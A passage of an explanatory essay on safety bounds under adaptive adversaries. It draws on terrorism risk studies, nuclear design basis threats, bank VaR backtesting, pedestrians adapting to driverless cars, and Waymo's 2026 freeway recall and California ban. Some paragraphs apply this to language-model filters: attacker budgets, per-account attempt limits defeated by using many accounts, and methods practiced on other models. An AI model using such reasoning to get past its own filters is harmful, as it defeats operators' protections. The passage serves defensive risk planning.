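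Past success rates can mislead even if the attacker never sees the analysis. In another of their invented examples, 46 percent of type A attacks have succeeded but only 11 percent of type B, so the defender strengthens the defenses against type A. But the attackers had used nearly all their elite members for type A. Elite members succeeded in 50 percent of their type A attacks and 91 percent of their few type B attacks. The corresponding rates for ordinary members were 5 and 10 percent. If the new defenses drove everyone to type B, the overall success rate would rise from 29 to 49 percent. The logs of a language model's filter could mislead its operator in the same way, because they reflect which methods attackers have chosen so far and who used them.

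Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic is right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice or whether the alternatives do better.

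Brown and Cox also cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts forecast political events slightly worse than random guessing. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since his later forecasting tournaments found people who did much better than chance. But the people and governments whose actions were being forecast in those tournaments rarely had a reason to read the forecasts and do the opposite.

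### Fitting a tail to attack sizes

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, found that terrorism looks surprisingly regular in aggregate. They analyzed the death tolls of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. After removing the September 11, 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, they estimated how likely at least one attack of that size had been.

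In a simple version of their calculation, 994 attacks killed at least ten people, and the chance that one of these kills at least $x$ people is $(x/10)^{-1.4}$. For 2,749 deaths, this is about 1 in 2,600. The chance of at least one such attack is therefore

$$1 - e^{-994/2600} \approx 32\%$$

The main estimates, from several tail shapes, ranged from 11 to 35 percent, and their 90 percent intervals together spanned 6 to 67 percent. An exponent of 1.4 corresponds to a shape parameter ξ of about 0.7, a far heavier tail than one would expect for braking.

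They also forecast the chance of another attack of that size somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021:

| Deadly attacks per year | Forecast from three tail shapes |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4–12% |
| 2,000 | 19–46% |
| 10,000 | 64–94% |

The number of attacks affects the forecast more than the choice of tail does, and it is the input that depends most directly on attackers' decisions. It rose twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

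The method treats attack sizes as independent draws from a distribution that does not change. Clauset and Woodard think this assumption works well enough worldwide and over decades, but write that it would be "foolish" to believe it in a very strong sense. They also do not model efforts to prevent attacks, so their historical estimate applies under the security measures of that period.

The journal printed several responses, two of them under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013). In one of the two, White uses assassinations of US presidents to show how badly history can predict rare human acts. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none over the next 40 years, because no president had ever been assassinated, but three were. A forecaster in 1902 would have expected about five in the 20th century, but there was one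 more.

In the other response, Cui, Rohe and Zhang tested the method on simulated data. In two of six setups, the 90 percent intervals for the probability of a catastrophic attack contained the true value only 64 and 71 percent of the time. The simulated attacks were independent and came from a fixed distribution, so attackers who adapt would add further error. In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that modern statistics offers no clear way to choose among tail models that disagree, partly because the answer depends on the threshold.

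This work is compatible with Brown and Cox because it addresses a different question. A worldwide total can be fairly stable even though each group of attackers adapts. An insurer could use that total, but it wouldn't help someone decide which building to protect. Similarly, a forecast of how many attacks will succeed against all language models next year might be reasonably accurate, but a company couldn't use it to predict which weakness in its filter an attacker will find.

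### Planning for the worst case in a set

A defender who cannot estimate the attacker's probabilities can instead consider every set of probabilities the attacker might plausibly act on. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an attacker who can strike one of two targets. An attack has a 30 percent chance of success on target A and a 60 percent chance on target B. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills a million people. The defender can either protect one target heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which reduces the deaths to 200,000 at either target.

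Because B is the more promising target, a conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and protects only B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work. The table shows the expected number of deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures:

| What the attacker can find out | Protect A heavily | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
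| Whether an attack on B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can compare the worst number in each column and choose the column where it is lowest. This is the minimax rule, and here it favors protecting both targets lightly. In the more general form that Brown and Cox recommend, called robust optimization, the defender solves

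$$\min_{d}\; \max_{q \in Q}\; \sum_a q(a)\,L(d,a)$$

where $L(d,a)$ is the loss if defense $d$ is in place and attack $a$ succeeds, $q(a)$ is the probability that attack $a$ takes place and succeeds, and $Q$ is the set of probabilities that the defender considers possible. If $Q$ has only one member, this reduces to ordinary expected loss.

If the attacker in this example can't find out anything, the cautious choice of protecting both targets lightly leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting B alone.

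By Brown and Cox's own numbers, when the attacker can research both targets, the chance of an attack falls from 100 to 72 percent, but the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 percent, because the attacker no longer wastes effort on attacks that would fail. This contradicts their claim that the defender faces the lowest risk in this case because the attacker will call off some attacks.

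RSS already uses minimax reasoning, since it assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as its bound allows. The difficulty is in choosing which possibilities to include. The analyst usually makes that choice, and should base it on evidence of what attackers can learn and do, not how often they have attacked. If the set includes everything imaginable, the defense becomes as unusable as a car that expects every vehicle ahead to stop instantly.

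### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators set bounds on the attackers that plants must plan for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to defend "with high assurance" against a design basis threat, a general description of the adversaries that a plant's security must be able to defeat. The threat has been part of the regulations since 1979, and its public version describes the kinds of capability that attackers may have, while details such as their number are secret. According to the Federal Register (2007), plant operators base each site's defensive strategy on the design basis threat.

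The NRC's commissioners choose the threat after their staff study intelligence about terrorists. In 2005, Congress required the NRC to consider 12 factors when it next revised the threat. These factors include modern weapons and attackers with detailed knowledge of how a plant operates (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC revised the threat after September 11, 2001. *Nuclear Power Plants* (GAO, 2006) found that the process was generally logical but that some of the changes were not clearly linked to an analysis of the terrorist threat. The NRC's threat staff made recommendations, asked the nuclear industry and others for comments, and then changed some of the recommendations. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence, but GAO (2006) concluded that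 the process "created the appearance" that the changes reflected what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against.

Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because the NRC had no reviewable criteria for departing from its staff's recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's (2006) summary of the finding. GAO recommended that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria. It also reported that the process had changed so that the threat staff give senior managers an initial assessment before anyone asks the industry for its views. The campaign group POGO made a related complaint in *GAO Report* that two sites under the NRC held the same sensitive nuclear material as government weapons sites but had to prepare for only about half as many attackers.

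Considering what a defender can handle is legitimate, but a bound chosen for that reason is not evidence about attackers. Intel's limit on sideways drift has the same weakness, because Intel chose it to fit the width of a lane. A regulator could avoid the confusion by publishing separate statements of what attackers can probably do and how much of it the defender must withstand.

Every three years, each plant must stage an exercise in which a mock adversary force tries to break in. By March 30, 2006, the NRC had inspected these exercises at 27 of 65 sites. They test whether the guards can defeat the design basis threat, but provide no evidence that real attackers will stay within it. The threat also has no stated frequency, which makes it as hard to refute as the hurricane engineers used to design New Orleans's defenses.

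A design basis threat for a language model could specify the attacker's access, knowledge, budget and time. The operator can then convert the budget into a number of attempts. Suppose a new account costs an attacker $10 and the operator closes it after 20 blocked requests, so each attempt costs 50 cents. A budget of $5,000 buys 10,000 attempts. If each has a fixed 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce this to 1 percent, the operator could raise the cost per attempt to $50 or improve the filter until each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance.

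The operator can collect evidence for some of these numbers by hiring testers to attack the system and recording how much time and money they need. Their results give an upper limit on what a successful attack requires, since someone else may find a way that takes less time or money. The figures will also go out of date as AI tools make attempts cheaper. A list of capabilities can also leave out a whole type of attacker, as British pandemic plans left out diseases that did not behave like influenza.

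### Limits the defender can enforce

An operator can set some bounds itself instead of estimating them. It can limit how many requests an account may send, close accounts after repeated blocked requests, or withhold the scores behind a refusal. It can check in its own software that each limit works, and check its records to see how many ordinary users the limit would affect. A limit on blocked requests should inconvenience fewer people than a limit on all requests, if the filter seldom blocks harmless ones.

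Suppose the operator wants an attacker to have no more than a 1 percent chance of success. With a fixed chance of 1 in 10,000 per attempt, the limit can be 100 attempts. If the chance grows by 5 percent with each attempt, as in the table at the start of this section, the limit has to be 36. Revealing less in each refusal slows this growth, and Li's experiment suggests the effect can be large.

But the operator limits attempts per account, whereas the calculation is per person. Someone with 100 accounts gets 10,000 attempts under a limit of 100, which raises their chance of success from 1 to 63 percent even if they learn nothing between attempts. To justify the limit, the operator needs evidence of how many accounts one person can obtain, such as how often its identity checks catch duplicates. People who share their results count as one attacker in the calculation.

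A limit on attempts also does little against an attacker who already has a working method, perhaps from practicing on a similar model elsewhere. Restricting what the system can do, such as which files an AI agent can open, is more robust because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got past the filter. This is the closest equivalent to Li's use of features that attackers cannot change, and it likewise makes the system less useful.

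### Pedestrians who learn that the car will stop

Most people who adapt to a driverless car mean no harm. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to model crossing the street as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver both want to go first, and pedestrians often hold back because the driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. A driverless car that always yields removes that danger, so in the model pedestrians can step out with impunity, and the cars' caution slows them down in city traffic.

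A safety envelope can therefore change the behavior it was designed to withstand. If $X$ is some aspect of behavior and $b$ is the bound on it, the designer can measure $\Pr(X > b)$ among people who are used to human drivers. But once the car is on the road, the relevant probability is $\Pr(X > b \mid b \text{ in force})$, which may be higher. This problem is similar to the Lucas critique in economics, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships measured under one policy may not hold under another.

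Adaptation affects some bounds more than others. Pedestrians won't run faster because a car is driverless, so a bound on running speed should still hold. But they may cross closer in front of it, so a bound based on the gaps people leave for human drivers could soon be out of date.

In an early field experiment, *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and observed how 67 people dealt with the apparently empty car. Most interactions went smoothly unless the car misbehaved. But these people could not learn from repeated encounters how the car would respond, so the experiment could not test Millard-Ball's prediction.

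Robotaxi services have since given people that chance, and some have taken it. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco blocked a Waymo car to harass the woman inside, which a human driver might not have tolerated. Such incidents don't establish whether ordinary pedestrians now leave smaller gaps. Waymo said in 2025 that it was making its cars more assertive so that they would fit better into traffic, which should also make people less tempted to step out in front of them.

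A pedestrian who misjudges a gap can get hurt, so this kind of adaptation probably has a natural limit. Once habits settle, a designer can measure them again and use the statistical methods for ordinary behavior, but an attacker may respond to the new bound by changing tactics again. A robotaxi company could look for adaptation by comparing the gaps pedestrians accept in cities where its cars have driven for years and in cities where they have just arrived. Cities differ in other ways, so following the same intersections from the first day of service would be better.

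## Checking a bound in service and planning for its breach

A bound that fits people's behavior when a car enters service may stop fitting it as brakes, traffic and habits change. The company can check by comparing how often people exceed the bound with the rate it promised. People can sometimes exceed even a correct bound, so the company also has to plan for when they do.

### Counting exceedances

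Suppose a company promises that drivers ahead will exceed its braking bound once per million kilometers on average. Over the next three million kilometers, they exceed it eight times. If the promise is true and the exceedances are independent, the count has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, and the chance of eight or more is

$$P(X \ge 8) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{7} \frac{e^{-3}\,3^k}{k!} \approx 1.2\%$$

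This could be bad luck, but the bound is probably too low. The 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 1.2 to 5.3 exceedances per million kilometers, so the bound could be slightly or seriously too low.

Zero exceedances in three million kilometers would only just support the promise at 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. With one exceedance, the company would need 4.7 million kilometers, and with two, 6.3 million. Moderate errors are easy to miss. If drivers exceed the bound twice as often as promised, a company that raises the alarm at seven exceedances in three million kilometers has a 61 percent chance of missing the error.

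An exceedance that harms no one is as much evidence about a bound as one that causes a collision. For example, a driver may brake harder than the bound when the car behind is far enough back to be in no danger. In the earlier example, one exceedance in 100 caused a serious crash, so a company that counted only serious crashes would need about 100 times as much driving to observe as many events.

The exposure must also match the conditions the promise covers. If the promise concerns driving behind another car, counting kilometers on an empty road makes the rate look better than it is. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found a similar mistake in how most banks tested their forecasts of trading losses. The banks used profit figures that included fees and commissions, which the forecasts did not cover. This extra income can offset losses and let a bad model pass the test.

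### Bounds too rare to count

To support a promise of one exceedance per billion kilometers, a fleet would have to drive three billion kilometers without one. At 6 million miles a week, that would take about six years, and traffic would change in the meantime. But a single exceedance can be enough to refute the promise, as with the Ahr flood. If the promise were true, the chance of seeing at least one exceedance within three million kilometers would be 0.3 percent.

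The company can also test the curve from which it extrapolated the bound. The fitted tail in the braking example, with ξ = −0.1, put the billion-kilometer bound at 10 m/s². It also predicts how often drivers should exceed lower levels. The table compares its predictions for three million kilometers with those of an exponential tail that has the same average excess over 4 m/s²:

| Braking above | Expected stops, ξ = −0.1 | Expected stops, ξ = 0 |
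|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 169 | 192 |
| 7 m/s² | 27 | 48 |
| 8 m/s² | 2.9 | 12 |
| 10 m/s² | 0.003 | 0.8 |

Stops above 10 m/s² will probably be rare under either tail, but the counts above 7 and 8 m/s² should show which tail is more accurate.

Counts at lower levels may not reveal a separate group of drivers. The panicking drivers in the earlier example would add about six stops in three million kilometers, all above 8 m/s². That would triple the expected count above 8 m/s², but only raise the expected count above 7 m/s² from 27 to 33, an increase that could easily be chance. The company should therefore compare counts at several levels and give the most weight to the highest levels that still have a few events.

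### The Kupiec test and the Basel zones

Banks have decades of experience with this kind of check, which they call backtesting. A bank's value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss it expects to exceed with a stated probability. At the 99 percent level, trading losses should exceed the VaR on one day in 100. Regulators use the bank's own risk model to set how much capital it must hold, so a bank that underestimates its risk can save money.

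The standard test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. If losses exceed the VaR on $I$ of $T$ days, the observed rate is $\hat\alpha = I/T$, and the test compares it with the promised rate $\alpha$:

$$\text{POF} = 2\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\hat\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{T-I}\left(\frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{I}\right]$$

The result is zero if the rates match and grows as they diverge. If the model is accurate and the sample is large, the result exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. The eight exceedances in three million kilometers give about 5.7, so the test rejects the company's promise.

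A year of trading is a small sample, however. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) cites Kupiec's finding that a test on one year of data has only a 65 percent chance of detecting a bank whose losses exceed its VaR on 3 percent of days instead of the stated 1 percent. With two years of data, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

Regulators handle this uncertainty with three zones. The next table shows how often models of different accuracy fall in each zone over 250 trading days. It is calculated from *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation.

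| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | True rate 1% (accurate) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

No single cut-off would clear most accurate models and catch most inaccurate ones. In the amber zone, the bank can present more information about its model but must hold more capital. In the red zone, the capital requirement rises further, and the supervisor may forbid the bank from using the model. The bank must document and explain every exceedance. A carmaker could respond in similar steps, for example by widening the following distance while it investigates an amber result.

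Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a day with missing data counts as an exceedance. A fleet operator could hardly copy this rule, because the fleet's sensors probably lose track of other cars far more often than those cars exceed a bound set for rare behavior. But the operator should check whether tracking fails most often during violent maneuvers, since those failures would hide the exceedances being counted.

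Banks can also test several levels at once. Campbell simulated a year of trading and compared Kupiec's test with one that counts losses in four bands. When a model wrongly assumed constant volatility, the four-band test rejected it in 33 percent of runs and Kupiec's test rejected it in 26 percent. The improvement is modest, and the four-band test may also reject a model for errors in ordinary losses that hardly matter for safety.

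### Bank models in 2007 and 2008

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied the daily records of five large American banks. Before June 2007, losses exceeded the 99 percent VaR on 0 to 0.4 percent of days at the four banks with enough data. During the financial crisis, the rates at all five ranged from 2.7 to 10 percent.

Over the whole period, the two errors largely canceled out. At all but one bank, the total count was statistically consistent with the promised rate of 1 percent, even though nearly all the exceedances came during the crisis. A carmaker that pooled data from a mild summer and an icy winter could likewise meet its yearly target with a bound that is far too low on ice.

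The Swiss bank UBS had 16 exceedances in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007). An accurate model would have produced more than 20 in the intervening years, so their long absence was evidence that the model was wrong, though the bank could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a safety margin.

Most of the five American banks estimated losses by applying past market movements to their current positions. They used about three years of history on average and typically updated it with a delay of about a month, so their estimates rose slowly when markets became volatile. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried models that raise their forecast of volatility soon after a large gain or loss. During the crisis, losses still exceeded these models' estimates too often, but less often than they exceeded the banks' own, and the exceedances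 no longer clustered. However, the models raised their estimates too much after a single bad day.

The count also doesn't measure how far each loss exceeded the VaR. At one bank, the largest exceedance during the crisis was nearly 40 times its average VaR. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that the banks' models became too cautious again after the crisis.

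### Clusters, drift and updating

A simple check for clustering compares how often an exceedance follows another exceedance with how often one follows an ordinary day. Campbell gives an invented example in which losses exceed a VaR on 5 percent of days overall, as intended, but on 20 percent of days that follow an exceedance. Even a test designed for this pattern detects it in only 56 percent of one-year samples. Each test is also designed for one kind of pattern, so a test that compares consecutive days could miss exceedances that recur a week apart.

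Suppose the eight hard stops in the first example were clustered in two groups of four, each on a single icy morning. If exceedances usually come in fours and the promised average is correct, the chance of two or more such groups in three million kilometers is about 17 percent, so the eight stops are no longer strong evidence that the overall rate is higher than promised. They do suggest that the bound is too low for ice. The company should record the weather, the place and the type of vehicle ahead for each exceedance so it can find such groups.

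Gradual change needs a different check, because years of good results can hide a recent deterioration. The robotaxi fleet in the earlier example expected about 1.3 exceedances a week. It could keep a running score, called a CUSUM chart, by adding each week's count, subtracting 1.9, and resetting the score to zero whenever it goes negative. The score stays low while the promise holds, but climbs by about 0.7 a week if the rate doubles. With an alarm at a score of 8, the fleet would detect the doubling after about 11 weeks on average, and false alarms would come at most about once in five years.

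A period without exceedances is weak evidence that a bound can be lowered. Even if the true rate is exactly the promised one exceedance per million kilometers, 37 percent of million-kilometer periods will contain none. A company that lowered the bound after each of these periods would soon have one that is too low.

Before loosening a bound, the company should check how often drivers have already exceeded the proposed value, which it can count because the fleet records all hard braking. To support a rate of one exceedance per 7.2 million km, it needs 21.6 million km without any, which a fleet of Waymo's size drives in a little over two weeks. But two weeks of data from June are weak evidence about January, so the company should also require at least a full year of data. It can tighten a bound sooner, because a bound that is too strict for a few months only makes the envelope somewhat less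 permissive.

Old extremes should stay in the data. The Basel rules let a bank scale up past market movements to reflect recent stress if it tells the supervisor first, but they forbid rescaling that shortens the period of data used. After any change to a bound, the company also has to start a new count of breaches, because only later events can test the new bound, as only future floods can test the Ahr's revised flood level.

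### Designing for what lies beyond the bound

Structural engineers often design for two levels of load, as in the Norwegian rules for offshore platforms. The European earthquake code, Eurocode 8, recommends limiting damage to ordinary buildings in a 95-year earthquake, and allowing damage but preventing collapse in the much rarer 475-year one.

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the European Union put its nuclear plants through stress tests. Operators had to examine floods and earthquakes beyond the design basis, estimate the remaining margin, and look for cliff-edge effects, where a slightly worse event has much worse consequences. For example, water may spill over a dike and flood the site, or a plant that has lost all other power may drain its batteries. Operators can find these effects by increasing the load step by step in their calculations, without knowing how likely each step is.

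The same exercise works for following distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed $v$, the rear car keeps exactly the RSS gap for the bound $b_f$, and the front driver brakes harder, at $b$. If the rear car brakes at $b_r$, in the worst case it hits the stopped front car at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = v\sqrt{b_r\left(\frac{1}{b_f}-\frac{1}{b}\right)}$$

The table uses the 8.7 m/s² bound and a rear car that brakes at 6 m/s²:

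| Actual braking of the front car | Impact speed at 50 km/h | Impact speed at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 m/s² or less | No impact | No impact |
| 9 m/s² | 8 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 10 m/s² | 15 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 12 m/s² | 22 km/h | 57 km/h |

The impact speed rises most steeply just beyond the bound. At 130 km/h, exceeding the bound by only 0.3 m/s² causes an impact at 20 km/h. But the gap is then 2.5 m too short, so a small buffer would prevent that collision.

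For a car, the second level could, for instance, require the impact speed to stay below 30 km/h even if the car ahead brakes at 12 m/s². The existing gap meets this invented limit at speeds up to about 69 km/h. At 130 km/h, the car would need about 15 m more than its 58 m gap. Slowing down in poor conditions also helps, because the impact speed is proportional to the travelling speed.

Handing control to a person suits slower problems, such as worsening fog. It is useless when the car ahead brakes hard, because the event lasts only a few seconds. If the problem affects a whole type of road or weather, the operator can stop running the cars in those conditions and keep running them in others.

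For a language model, the cliff may be the point at which a working attack spreads. An operator can limit the damage by quickly blocking the attack's wording, or by requiring human approval before an AI agent takes any action that it can't undo.

### Safety indicators and Waymo's freeway service

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses safety performance indicators to connect monitoring to the safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that its product is safe enough. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, used to test whether a particular claim in that argument still holds. One claim might be that drivers exceed the braking bound no more than once per 7.2 million km. If the indicator crosses its threshold, the manufacturer has to correct the argument or the car, even if nobody has been hurt.

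Waymo's freeway service illustrates why crash rates alone aren't enough. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the cars could fail to recognize a construction zone, or could put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards. Freeway service later resumed, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

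The problem returned with the eleven incursions in October and November described earlier. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The department called the incursions an imminent hazard and noted that they had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. Despite the headline, the order covers only California, but Waymo chose to extend the pause to its other freeway markets.

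Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes another incident behind the order. A Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars deliberately hold back the vehicles behind them. A more extreme bound on speed or braking would not have helped if the software did not recognize what the officers were doing.

None of the eleven incursions ended in a crash, so an indicator based on crashes would have missed them all. An indicator that tracked entries into closed lanes, with a threshold set before service resumed, could have given Waymo a reason to stop after the first few.

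Waymo withdrew passenger service only from freeways, where the problem had occurred. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, and the company said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

The California restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. A numerical test would make that condition clearer. The eleven incursions came in 40 days, or one every 3.6 days. Waymo would need about 109 days without an incursion, at the same volume of driverless freeway driving, to show with 95 percent confidence that a fix had cut the rate to a tenth. The order forbids that driving in California, but Waymo could instead count approaches to closed lanes on a test track or with a specialist at the wheel. If the software handled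 300 realistic and varied approaches without an error, its failure rate would probably be below 1 percent per approach. Whether that is low enough depends on how many closures the fleet encounters.
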